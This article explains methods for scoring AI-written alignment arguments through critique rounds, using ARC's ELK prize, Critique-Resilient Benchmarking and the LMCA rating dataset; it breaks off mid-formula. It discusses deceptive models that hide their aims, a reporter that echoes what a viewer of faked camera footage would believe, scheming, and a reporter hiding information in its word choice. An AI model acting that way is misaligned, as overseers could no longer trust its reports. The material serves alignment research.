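# Scoring AI-generated alignment arguments by whether they survive adversarial critique

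## Why arguments without an answer key are scored by attack

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it and report what it did. They also make arguments about what a training method, a safety plan or a future system will do, which no one can yet settle by experiment or proof. One way to score such an argument is to let critics attack it, let its author respond, and record whether the argument survives.

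Suppose a developer rewards a model only for what it achieves within a single task lasting a few minutes. A researcher argues that this training can never produce a deceptive model, meaning one that behaves well in order to hide an aim its developers would reject:

1. The training rewards the model only for results inside one short task.
2. A model has a reason to hide its aims only if it cares about something beyond the task, such as keeping developers from changing those aims later.
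3. Rewarding results inside one task does not lead a model to care about anything beyond it.
4. So the training cannot produce a deceptive model.

Testers who caught such a model deceiving them would refute the argument at once. But if they find nothing, the model may have no hidden aim or may hide one well, and the test results look the same either way. The conclusion also covers models more capable than any that exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers cannot safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, small models that they deliberately train to misbehave, and readings of a model's internal activity. They then need another argument for how far a good result on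 a stand-in applies to the real system.

Proof runs into a different obstacle, because a theorem holds only for the definitions it uses. A mathematician could define "caring about something beyond the task" formally and prove that the training never produces it, but someone would still have to argue that the definition matches what the researcher meant. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about formal alignment work in general, arguing that much of its contribution lies in the formalization and that no formal method can check whether a formalization is adequate.

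### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work has a crisp metric, so an evaluator only has to check whether the number improved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Alignment research also has metrics, such as how often a model cheats on its tests.

In normal science, which for him includes mathematics as well as biology and physics, researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well run or whether the interpretation fits the other data. He thinks people still answer these fairly well, because experiments keep correcting them and because they have strong methods for checking mathematics and logic. A lot of alignment research is of this kind, such as the finding that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely.

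*Conceptual research* is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment, proof or known answer is available at the time. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he lists Nick Bostrom's 2014 case for worrying about the problem, early proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. In a later essay, he adds that philosophy is only one part of conceptual research.

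The definition covers work that cannot be checked yet, even if it can be checked later. A forecast about the 2040s therefore counts. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it does not count because physicists could check its predictions and mathematics. Work can also change category as it becomes testable. Researchers can now run experiments on the debate proposals, which they could not do when the idea was new.

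Other writers make nearly the same distinction. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of objections with expert ratings, call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by debating arguments. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones. They consider some fuzzy tasks easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. They worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they think alignment research has many of these.

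Carlsmith thinks people judge conceptual research poorly, mostly because of its record. Disagreement in philosophy, politics and futurism is widespread and persistent. Sciences also seem weaker to him where the usual checks are weak: economists often cannot run controlled experiments, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and physicists struggle to settle disputes that yield no testable prediction. He thinks the clearest progress in philosophy seems to be in its most formal work, such as impossibility results. For alignment, he cites a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the problem, that the effective altruism movement had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and could not work out who was right.

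This impression of intellectual history is not based on measurements, and lasting disagreement about a conclusion does not show that people misjudge the individual arguments. Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work, such as a novel argument or a forceful objection, but much less about the answers to the big questions. He still sees the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

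Cooper and colleagues take the same observation further, claiming that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and easier still in the context of a particular exchange. Nobody can say with confidence whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. But if Alice proposes it and Bob objects that it breaks down when utilities are infinite, most people can see that Bob has a sensible point, and that the point becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit that their thesis is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that few high-level philosophical debates have ever been settled, while both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. This supports the claim that people can agree on which objections matter, but scoring by attack requires the stronger claim that they can agree on whether an objection succeeds.

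### Why a score, and why attack

Scores are needed because AI is taking over more of the work. According to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), AI-assisted output might dwarf what people write unaided once models can do risk-reducing research at expert level. People will then need to tell whether the AI-assisted arguments are as good as the unaided ones, which is a lower bar than whether they are true. Carlsmith sets the same bar when he asks for evaluation good enough to get AI systems to produce work at the level of top human experts.

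He also explains why reading an AI's argument the way one reads a colleague's paper may not be enough. Evaluators can examine the output or the process that produced it. With a human author they usually do both, since they have some evidence that the author was honestly trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about an AI, so they have to rely more on examining the text. That can fail if the AI has learned to play to the evaluator's biases, or if the evaluator has no idea what to think. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated alignment research to contain systematic errors that its reviewers miss.

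Where a metric exists, the comparison is fairly easy to run. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set AI agents to reduce known faults such as deception and flattery of users, and compared their methods with ideas from 28 human researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The agents overtook the best human ideas after an average of six hours. The conditions were unequal, because the agents could test a method, look at the score and try again, while each human had up to eight hours to develop an idea that got only one attempt. But the study could use benchmarks chosen in advance to determine which fix worked better, and no benchmark can do that for the four-line argument about deception.

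Without an answer key, arguments can be scored by experts who don't know who wrote them. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), philosophers rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions and placed the AI's above those of human experts, by 4.6 to 4.2 for clarity and 3.8 to 3.6 for originality. But the result can depend on who does the rating. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI and human reviewers blindly rated 32 one-page research proposals. The AI reviewers scored AI-written proposals about a point above human-written ones, and the human reviewers showed no such bias. Ratings may also favor persuasive arguments over valid ones. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) note in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that frontier models now persuade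 better than expert human debaters, which could make an invalid justification hard to spot.

An attack replaces one large judgement with several smaller ones. A human checker may be unable to certify a fifty-page proof but can often decide whether one alleged error is real. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to score answers in mathematics. An answer counts as correct if critics fail to establish any fault in it within a fixed budget. According to the paper, the method works best where there is concrete evidence that a wrong answer is wrong, such as a counterexample or a failing test. Objections to alignment arguments often lack such definite evidence, which is a good reason for caution in applying the paper's results to them.

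### The critique round

A *critique round* is one cycle of critique, reply and ruling on an *argument*, which can be anything from a paragraph to a long essay. Each round involves four roles. The *author* (a person, an AI or both) produced the argument and defends it. The *critic* (a person, an AI or a team) tries to show that the argument fails. The *adjudicator* (a person, model or panel) rules on whether the critic has succeeded. The *scorer* sets the rules and budgets beforehand and turns the rulings into a score.

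A critic of the argument about deception might attack its third premise. Earlier training could give a model long-term goals. The model could then earn as much reward on every short task as a model without such goals, so the new training would not remove them. This is a *critique*, one stated reason why the argument fails. The author might reply by limiting the claim to models with no earlier training, which repairs the logic but excludes most of the models anyone would want to apply it to.

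The adjudicator then has to decide whether the narrower claim is still the argument under test. If the adjudicator sides with the critic, the critique is *upheld*, and in this case it defeats the argument. Other upheld critiques are less serious, such as one that corrects an example the conclusion does not need. An argument *survives* if it completes a stated number of rounds without an upheld critique that defeats it.

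The ruling can't be better than the adjudicator's judgment. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate new string theory, even if AI systems debated the relevant considerations for them.

Whether an argument survives also depends on its critics. *Critic effort* is the hours, number of critics, attempts or computing power used to attack one argument. The *detection rate* is the chance that a given set of critics with a given budget will defeat a flawed argument, and the *false-alarm rate* is the chance that they will defeat a sound one. An experimenter can estimate the detection rate without an answer key by inserting a *planted flaw* into an argument and counting how often critics find it. Carlsmith similarly suggests writing subtly bad philosophical arguments to test whether AI assistance helps people catch the mistakes.

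A survival score is useful only to the extent that survival reflects the correctness of the argument and not just the strength and effort of the critics. Nearly every argument survives a lazy critic. Comparisons between AI-assisted and human work can also mislead if critics attack the two unequally. Suppose critics review 100 AI-assisted arguments and 100 human ones, all of them flawed. If they spend a day on each AI-assisted argument and refute 60, but only an hour on each human one and refute 30, the AI-assisted arguments score 40% and the human ones 70%.

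### The missing direct study

As of December 2026, eight searches of preprints and the web had found no published study that put AI-written and human-written alignment arguments through full critique rounds and compared the scores. The searches may have missed one, or a laboratory could have run one without publishing it.

*Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (Cox, 2026) comes closest to this method. It had Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o take turns defending and criticizing one alignment proposal, a framework based on peace studies. Over 72 messages, the models raised somewhat different objections. Claude's included the difficulty of telling real moral development from a simulation of it, while Gemini's included bias and scale. Cox takes a 42% rise in message length in the middle turns as a sign that the dialogue deepened, but length alone cannot establish that. Another copy of Claude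 assessed the quality of each exchange, but the study did not score whether the proposal survived criticism or compare the models with a human defender.

Human critics have attacked a real alignment argument at much greater length. Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about four person-months on it. One of the case's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offered two counterexamples that required no special stealth: the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight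 Capital more than $460 million.

With a right of reply, DeepMind could have pointed out that the Knight Capital loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers themselves had set for severe financial harm. It could also have objected that both cases were accidents, while its claim concerns deliberate harm. But DeepMind only clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, and no adjudicator ruled on the objections.

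Two of the studies above come closer to a full round, though on other subjects. Henselmans and colleagues had nine AI models defend their verdicts on moral dilemmas against critical questions, and AI judges scored the defences. Marro and colleagues had eight models answer mathematics questions, and added rulings on specific objections. Neither study scored human-written arguments. Most of the evidence on critics, replies and survival therefore comes from mathematics, code, philosophy and peer review, and mathematics and code usually have a right answer to check the critics against.

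## How a critique round is run

Whoever runs a critique round has to decide who may attack, what counts as a successful attack and when to stop. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had people look for situations in which a proposed training method would fail. Marro and colleagues had language models attack each other's mathematics, and Henselmans and colleagues questioned models about their moral verdicts. Of the three, only ARC's exercise dealt with alignment, and it had the loosest rules.

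### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method comes from Paul Christiano, one of its two researchers at the time. *My research methodology* describes how he alternates between inventing an alignment algorithm and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. One story is enough to rule an algorithm out, even if the events in it are unlikely. Christiano wants an algorithm that works in the worst case, so that its safety doesn't depend on what neural networks happen to learn. This is a much stricter requirement than working in practice, but he thinks it can make research faster, because finding one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than working out how it would really behave. He put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

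The stories critics use as objections also have to be possible. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI learns to predict the world by simulating it atom by atom, which doesn't help people tell whether someone has hacked their cameras. Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He replaced the atoms with a model that was merely alien to people, and the objection worked again. A scorer who had stopped after the first reply would have recorded that the argument survived.

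If he can't find a failure story, he makes the algorithm more specific, which makes it easier to attack. If a precise algorithm still holds up, he thinks researchers should build it and see how it works.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a counterexample. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose video looks good. But a plan that loses the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture may look as good as one that protects the diamond. The predictor must have accounted for the tampering somehow to forecast the fake picture, so the builder wants to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what really happened.

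The opening round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answers, and hopes that it will stay honest on hard ones.
2. The breaker describes a hypothetical test case. Here, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), but they use different variables.
3. The builder says what the reporter should do in that case, which is to translate the predictor's conclusions into terms that people use.
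4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. This one works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

Both reporters give the same answers on every easy case, so nothing in the training data favors the honest one, and the strategy fails. Christiano and colleagues accept this counterexample because a predictor could work like this, even though real AI systems probably reason in a messier way. The builder can then change the strategy and begin a new round. Their goal is a strategy for which they can't think of any counterexample despite trying hard, so the game has no fixed length and no judge apart from the players.

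### ARC's prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders to play the builder on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to handle every counterexample ARC had already described, so that a breaker would need to assume something new about the test case to defeat it. The entry did not have to solve ELK.

ARC listed nine features that a test case might have. For instance, translating between the AI's concepts and people's might be arbitrarily complicated, and tampering might leave nothing that people could later detect. ARC also warned entrants about its favorite attack, which was to assume that the AI would do whatever scored best in training, whether or not that was honest. A qualifying entry earned at least $5,000. ARC reserved $50,000 for a proposal that was new to ARC and was either especially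 promising or took a new idea to break.

Entrants could submit a vague idea only with a precise example of it or their own counterexample to the whole approach. This rule would be useful for alignment arguments in general, since critics have little to attack in a vague argument.

The standard for winning could also rise during the contest, so an idea good enough to win in January might not have won in February. When several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, and later entries had to address that counterexample too.

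The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was both critic and adjudicator. Entrants could send an outline beforehand and ask whether they were on the right track, but the rules did not provide for a reply to the final ruling. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. *ELK prize results* gives the final count as 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. That is about one prize for every six proposals, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

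When ARC announced the prize results, it published a counterexample to each family of winning ideas. One idea was to penalize a reporter during training for abrupt changes in its answers. Suppose a robber puts a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, first in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter should answer almost the same way about both. A reporter that copies a viewer's beliefs would say the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and still there on the tenth.

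ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" would then barely change the stored text but greatly change the world it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would change abruptly. ARC had looked for a definition of continuity that avoids this problem and had not found one.

Whether an entry won a prize depended on how much ARC had to assume to break it. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick was almost always available, so proposals it defeated got only an honorable mention. Other entrants blocked the trick, for instance by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent. To break those versions, ARC had to imagine a world with many details that the video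 leaves open, so that the reporter could hide information in what it said about them. ARC considered that a substantial extra assumption and awarded those proposals prizes.

Survival alone would have been a nearly useless score here because all the main ideas eventually failed. ARC could still rank them by the assumptions needed to defeat each one. Anyone scoring alignment arguments could do the same by recording the assumptions behind each successful critique along with the ruling.

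The ranking was rough, though. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It found one group of entries hard to rule on because the counterexample had the same structure as an old one but wasn't quite the same. It also wasn't sure that its counterexample to compressing the predictor's state was computationally feasible. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, so precise scoring wasn't the main aim.

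The contest did not produce a solution. The Alignment Research Center later described a different problem as central to its work on ELK, namely how to formalize the presumption of independence (roughly, treating two quantities as unrelated until there is evidence of a link).

### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

ARC's staff had to decide whether their own counterexamples were good enough. Marro and colleagues give a separate adjudicator a narrower decision. Each critique must include a *witness*, meaning evidence of the error, such as a counterexample, that the adjudicator can check by reading a short excerpt of the answer.

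They define a *critique-resilient* answer relative to a set of critics, a verifier (their term for the adjudicator) and a budget. The verifier examines each witness within the budget and rules it upheld, rejected or unresolved. The answer is critique-resilient if the verifier upholds no witness showing that it is wrong or too obscure to check. The definition also requires that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness, so an upheld claim of error proves that the answer is wrong. Survival proves only that these critics did not establish a flaw.

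Critics can make three types of claim:

- Incorrectness: the answer contains a specific error.
- Ill-posedness: the question is defective, for instance because it has two readings with different answers.
- Obscurity: the answer leaves out something that the verifier would need in order to check it within the budget.

The round then runs as follows:

1. A model writes a mathematics question and its own answer to it.
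2. All the other models may attack both. A single upheld critique removes the question.
3. Each of the other models answers the question, and loses if it can't.
4. The model that wrote the question accepts each answer or attacks it. An answer that it accepts survives.
5. If it attacks, the two models debate for up to five turns each. The models not involved then rule on the critique.
6. A unanimous ruling stands. If the judges disagree, a person reads the critique, the witness and the debate, and rules.

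Marro and colleagues drop a case if a critique shows that the question is ill-posed or if the human adjudicators can't settle it. A dropped case counts as neither survival nor defeat, because they can't learn anything about a model from its attempt to answer a defective question.

Only one critic, the model that wrote the question, attacks each answer in step 4, so "survived" can mean that the answer withstood a strong critic or only a weak one. A wrong answer also survives if the critic names the wrong error. But the answer's author can't rescue it by fixing it during the debate, because Marro and colleagues treat a fix as confirmation that the critic was right. That rule makes more sense for exam answers than for alignment arguments, where researchers may want the repaired version.

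In one case, the question was when the squares of an operator's eigenvalues have a finite sum. The model's answer called the square root of that sum the trace norm. The critic pointed out that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm adds up the absolute values. Anyone who knows the two definitions can check this without reading the rest of the answer. The model conceded, and most of the judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted against it, even though its explanation accepted the objection. A single dissenting vote was enough to send a case to a person.

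The experiment used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area, 352 in total. The seven other models then answered each question, which gave 2,464 pairs of questions and answers. Removing bad questions left 1,897 pairs. Critics objected to roughly 620 answers. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of these objections, rejected 10 and passed 44 on to people.

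Human adjudicators ruled on 186 critiques, including those from trial runs and earlier attempts at writing questions. The adjudicators all had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, and the work took them about 90 hours. If that figure covers all 186 critiques, each one took about half an hour on average.

Marro and colleagues used a statistical model to turn the wins and losses into a score for each AI model, and compared the scores with results on three mathematics competitions from 2025. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. They were this high largely because the models fell into two widely separated groups. Four got more than 80% on every competition, and the other four got less than 30%. A ranking that put the four strong models on top and ordered each group at random would reach 0.76 on average. The result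 shows that the procedure can separate strong models from weak ones, but not that it can order models of similar ability.

They also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, and the ranking hardly changed. It could not have changed much, because people had ruled on only 44 of the objections to answers.

To check the critics, Marro and colleagues used the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a proxy for the truth. The critics' verdicts matched these 88–96% of the time, depending on the critic. The share of answers that GPT-5.4 judged correct varied far more, from 15.7% for GPT-3.5, the weakest model, to 99% for the best. As a critic, though, GPT-3.5 matched GPT-5.4's verdicts 95.3% of the time. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

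This probably overstates how good the weak critics were. In the main stage, each model criticized answers to its own questions, and weak models may well write easier ones. GPT-3.5 wrote a usable question in only eight of the 44 areas. Overall agreement also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms.

Some errors survived critique. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it judged 160 pairs (4.2%) contradictory. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The share was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs of answers by frontier models. This check misses any error that both answers share.

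### Questions that come with the argument

A critic in that procedure has to find an error. Henselmans and colleagues instead start from a list of questions suited to the type of argument. The list comes from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his coauthors, who sorted everyday arguments into types and attached critical questions to each. For example, if someone argues that an action is right because of its consequences, a critic can ask how likely those consequences are and whether other consequences count against the action.

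Their protocol has four phases:

1. A model reads a moral dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning that it produced before the verdict from the justification that it gave to the reader, and put each through the remaining phases.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides which type of argument the text uses, normally from a list of 13, and rewrites the questions for that type to fit the dilemma.
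3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the defence. They rate whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion and whether they give enough reason to accept it. If the two judges disagree on whether a defence failed, a person decides.

The round ends after one set of answers, and nobody presses the model on a weak reply. The judges grade only how well the model defended its verdict, not whether the verdict was right.

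Henselmans and colleagues ran this on nine models and 200 dilemmas, which they chose because no option was clearly right. The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. This is clearly better than chance, since 18.2% of scored defences failed and two judges who each flagged that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed on about 30% of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, compared with less than 5% for each of the other models. Llama's high figure is partly due to a formatting problem.

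Those two models also failed most often, in 54.8% and 50.6% of cases, while the others failed in 1% to 13%. Most of the failed defences gave too little support for the conclusion or did not fully address the questions, and they were often heavily hedged. Almost none failed for being irrelevant.

All eight models whose reasoning was available defended that reasoning slightly better than the justification they had written for the reader. The gap was at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and part of it may come from the setup, because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts. The more important result for scoring is that each model's justification used a different type of argument from its reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. The questions depend on the type of argument, so in those cases the same verdict faced different questions depending on how the model presented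 it.

Fixed questions would still be better for comparing AI-assisted work with human work, because two authors who used the same type of argument would face nearly the same questions, however much effort the critic made. But a general question can easily miss the particular mistake that makes an argument fail.

### Which alignment errors have a witness?

Of these procedures, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking has the clearest rulings, so it would be the natural one to adopt if it worked for alignment arguments. Marro and colleagues leave open whether it suits subjects such as ethics and policy analysis. But some alignment errors do have witnesses. Consider the claim that a reporter must be honest if it answers every easy question about the diamond correctly. The breaker's objection to it fits in a small table:

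| What really happened | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Reporter that copies the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera working | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Diamond gone, camera working | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Diamond gone, picture faked | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The easy questions cover only the first two rows, because people can judge those cases from the video. Both reporters get these rows right, but the second reporter gets the third row wrong, so it is a counterexample and the claim fails. An adjudicator can check this in a minute without any opinion on how neural networks learn.

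The builder could reply with a weaker argument:

1. Many different reporters would answer every easy question correctly.
2. Training tends to find the simplest of them.
3. Reading off what the predictor has already worked out is simpler than simulating a person who watches the video.
4. So the training will probably produce an honest reporter.

The table no longer refutes the argument, because it only shows that a dishonest reporter is possible. The critic has to challenge a premise instead. Premise 3 looks doubtful, since translating the predictor's conclusions could be very complicated if its concepts are unlike ours. But it is unclear what the critic could give the adjudicator to check, since no excerpt of the argument contains a mistake and an experiment on a small model would not settle whether the premise is true.

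The builder also leaves out an alternative. A reporter might translate honestly when the predictor represents things in one way, and copy the viewer when it represents them in another. ARC raised a mixture like this against one of the prize-winning ideas. The alternative takes one sentence to describe, and anyone can confirm that the builder left it out. But the omission matters only if training is likely enough to produce such a reporter, and there is no quick way to check how likely it is.

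ARC avoided much of this difficulty with its worst-case standard, which requires a strategy to work in every possible situation, so one possible failure refutes it. But many alignment arguments are about what will probably happen. A scorer who applied the worst-case standard to those would test a stronger claim than the author made.

People can agree on a fact and still disagree about what it implies. For example, anyone can look up the CrowdStrike failure, but whether it counts against DeepMind's safety case is a matter of judgment.

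The other two types of claim don't solve the problem. A doubtful premise could count as obscurity, because Marro and colleagues define obscurity to include major claims made without justification. In mathematics, the author can fill the gap with a proof. But alignment arguments nearly always rest on some premise that nobody can prove yet, so critics could win almost every round this way, and the score would no longer separate good arguments from bad ones.

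The rule for ill-posed questions has the opposite problem. Under the rules for mathematics, if a critic shows that a word like "honest" or "simple" has two meanings, the question is dropped without penalty to whoever answered it. In an alignment argument, the author usually chose the word, so the ambiguity should count against the argument.

That leaves many critiques that an adjudicator can neither uphold nor reject, and the score depends heavily on how the scorer treats them. Suppose critics attack 100 alignment arguments. They defeat 20 with a clear witness and find nothing against 30. The other 50 face a serious doubt that nobody can settle. If the scorer drops those 50, 30 of the remaining 50 arguments survive, for a score of 60%. Counting them as survivals gives a score of 80%, and counting them as defeats gives 30%. This problem did not arise in the mathematics experiment, because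 all 1,897 cases that passed the first stage ended in either survival or defeat.

A scorer could at least report the unsettled arguments separately and ask the builders questions like those of Henselmans and colleagues. Asking "What else could this training produce?" would make the builder address the mixed reporter. The adjudicator could then grade the reply, but would still not know which reporter the training would produce.

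## Judging whether a critique succeeds

When a critique has no witness, the adjudicator has to estimate how much it weakens the argument. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues have made about 2,100 such estimates by hand. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains texts that take a position, critiques of those texts, and expert ratings of each critique.

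Cooper and colleagues' September 2025 paper, which explains their rubric, covers 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026, when they made LMCA part of a wider index, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

The positions come from books, blogs, student essays, language models and other sources, and cover subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Models wrote about half of the 951 critiques. The raters didn't see who had written a critique, though they could often guess. They spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and its critique. The positions' writers had no chance to reply, so the ratings show how well people judge a critique before any debate.

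### The rubric

The raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, two of which are *centrality* and *strength*. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how well the critique refutes those claims.

An attack's centrality is the proportion by which the conclusion's probability would fall if the attack succeeded. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z is 75% likely. Disproving X would lower Z to 50%. That drop of 25 points is a third of the original 75%, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3.

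A critique can be strong without being central. One of the rubric's examples is the position that AI's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that a perfect memory doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that has one. This counterexample may well refute the claim the critic attacks, but that claim isn't part of the position.

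The other five scales are:

- *Correctness*: the share of the critique that is true, with more weight on the claims that matter most to it.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a reader can pin down the critique's meaning after some effort. A dense proof can score 1.
- *Dead weight*: the share that neither makes a point nor clarifies one, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any.
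- *Single issue*: whether the critique sticks to one point. This describes the critique and is not a measure of quality.
- *Overall*: how good the critique is, all things considered. Raters start from strength times centrality and adjust for insight, clarity and errors. A score of 1 means a well-made refutation, and 0.5 means a significant problem with no extremely obvious answer.

A critique's strength and centrality matter most for a survival score. Correctness is a poor substitute, because a critique can be entirely true without weakening the position, or contain several mistakes and still refute it.

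Cooper and colleagues use only the product of strength and centrality, because raters can often split the same judgment between the two in different ways. For example, one position in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, on the grounds that it lets voters be honest without thinking about strategy. One critique is that voters still have to decide strategically how many candidates to approve. Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They differed about which claim the critique was attacking but agreed about how much it damaged the position, with products of 0.34 and 0.32 and the same overall score of 0.35.

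If the product is 0.25, for example, someone who was fully convinced by the position should lose a quarter of that confidence.

Under the rubric, a critique that merely calls a premise unjustified gets a low strength score, unless the premise is obviously suspect. For alignment arguments, this rule would stop critics from winning nearly every round by demanding proof of something nobody can prove yet. Appeals to authority count for nothing. A critique also loses strength if its point is "priced in", meaning anyone who would write the position must already know it.

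A critique is also weaker if a small and obvious change to the position would avoid it. But the rubric makes an exception for proposed methods. A critic who finds a loophole in an alignment technique should get a high score even if the loophole is easy to patch.

The rule on ambiguity is less suitable for scoring survival. A critique gets a very low score if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. This is sensible for rating critiques because it rewards critics who address both readings, but in a survival score it would reward authors for being vague.

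A scorer using the rubric would also have to choose a threshold at which a critique defeats the argument. If the threshold is a product of 0.5 and two unrelated critiques each score 0.4, neither defeats the argument, but together they should leave a reader with only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the original confidence. Alignment arguments often face several partial objections, so a scorer should record the products as well as the final ruling.

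### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion. One position in LMCA claims to have done it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One critique says that the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another says that it fails because premise 2 is a moral claim in disguise. Three people rated both critiques:

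| | "Premise 1 contains an ought" | "Premise 2 is a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The first critique is wrong because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone can accept that she believes it and still think it is false. Premise 2, however, can support the conclusion only if it implies the moral claim that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it.

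Both critiques attack the whole argument and conclude that it fails to derive moral claims from facts. An adjudicator who asked only whether that conclusion was right would give them the same score.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, made roughly this mistake. It scored the first critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, saying that the premise "smuggles in" moral content through the belief that it describes. As an adjudicator, it would have been right to reject the argument, but for a bad reason. The survival score would have looked right, but the author would have learned nothing about the real flaw.

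### Measuring a judge's errors

To compare models with people, Cooper and colleagues mainly check whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order. Take two critiques, $i$ and $j$, and suppose the expert's overall ratings are $r_i > r_j$. If the model's ratings are $m_i$ and $m_j$, its loss on the pair is

$$
L_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m_i > m_j \\ (r_i - r_j)/2 & \text{if } m_i = m_j \\ r_i - r_j & \text{if } m_i < m_j \end{cases}
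$$

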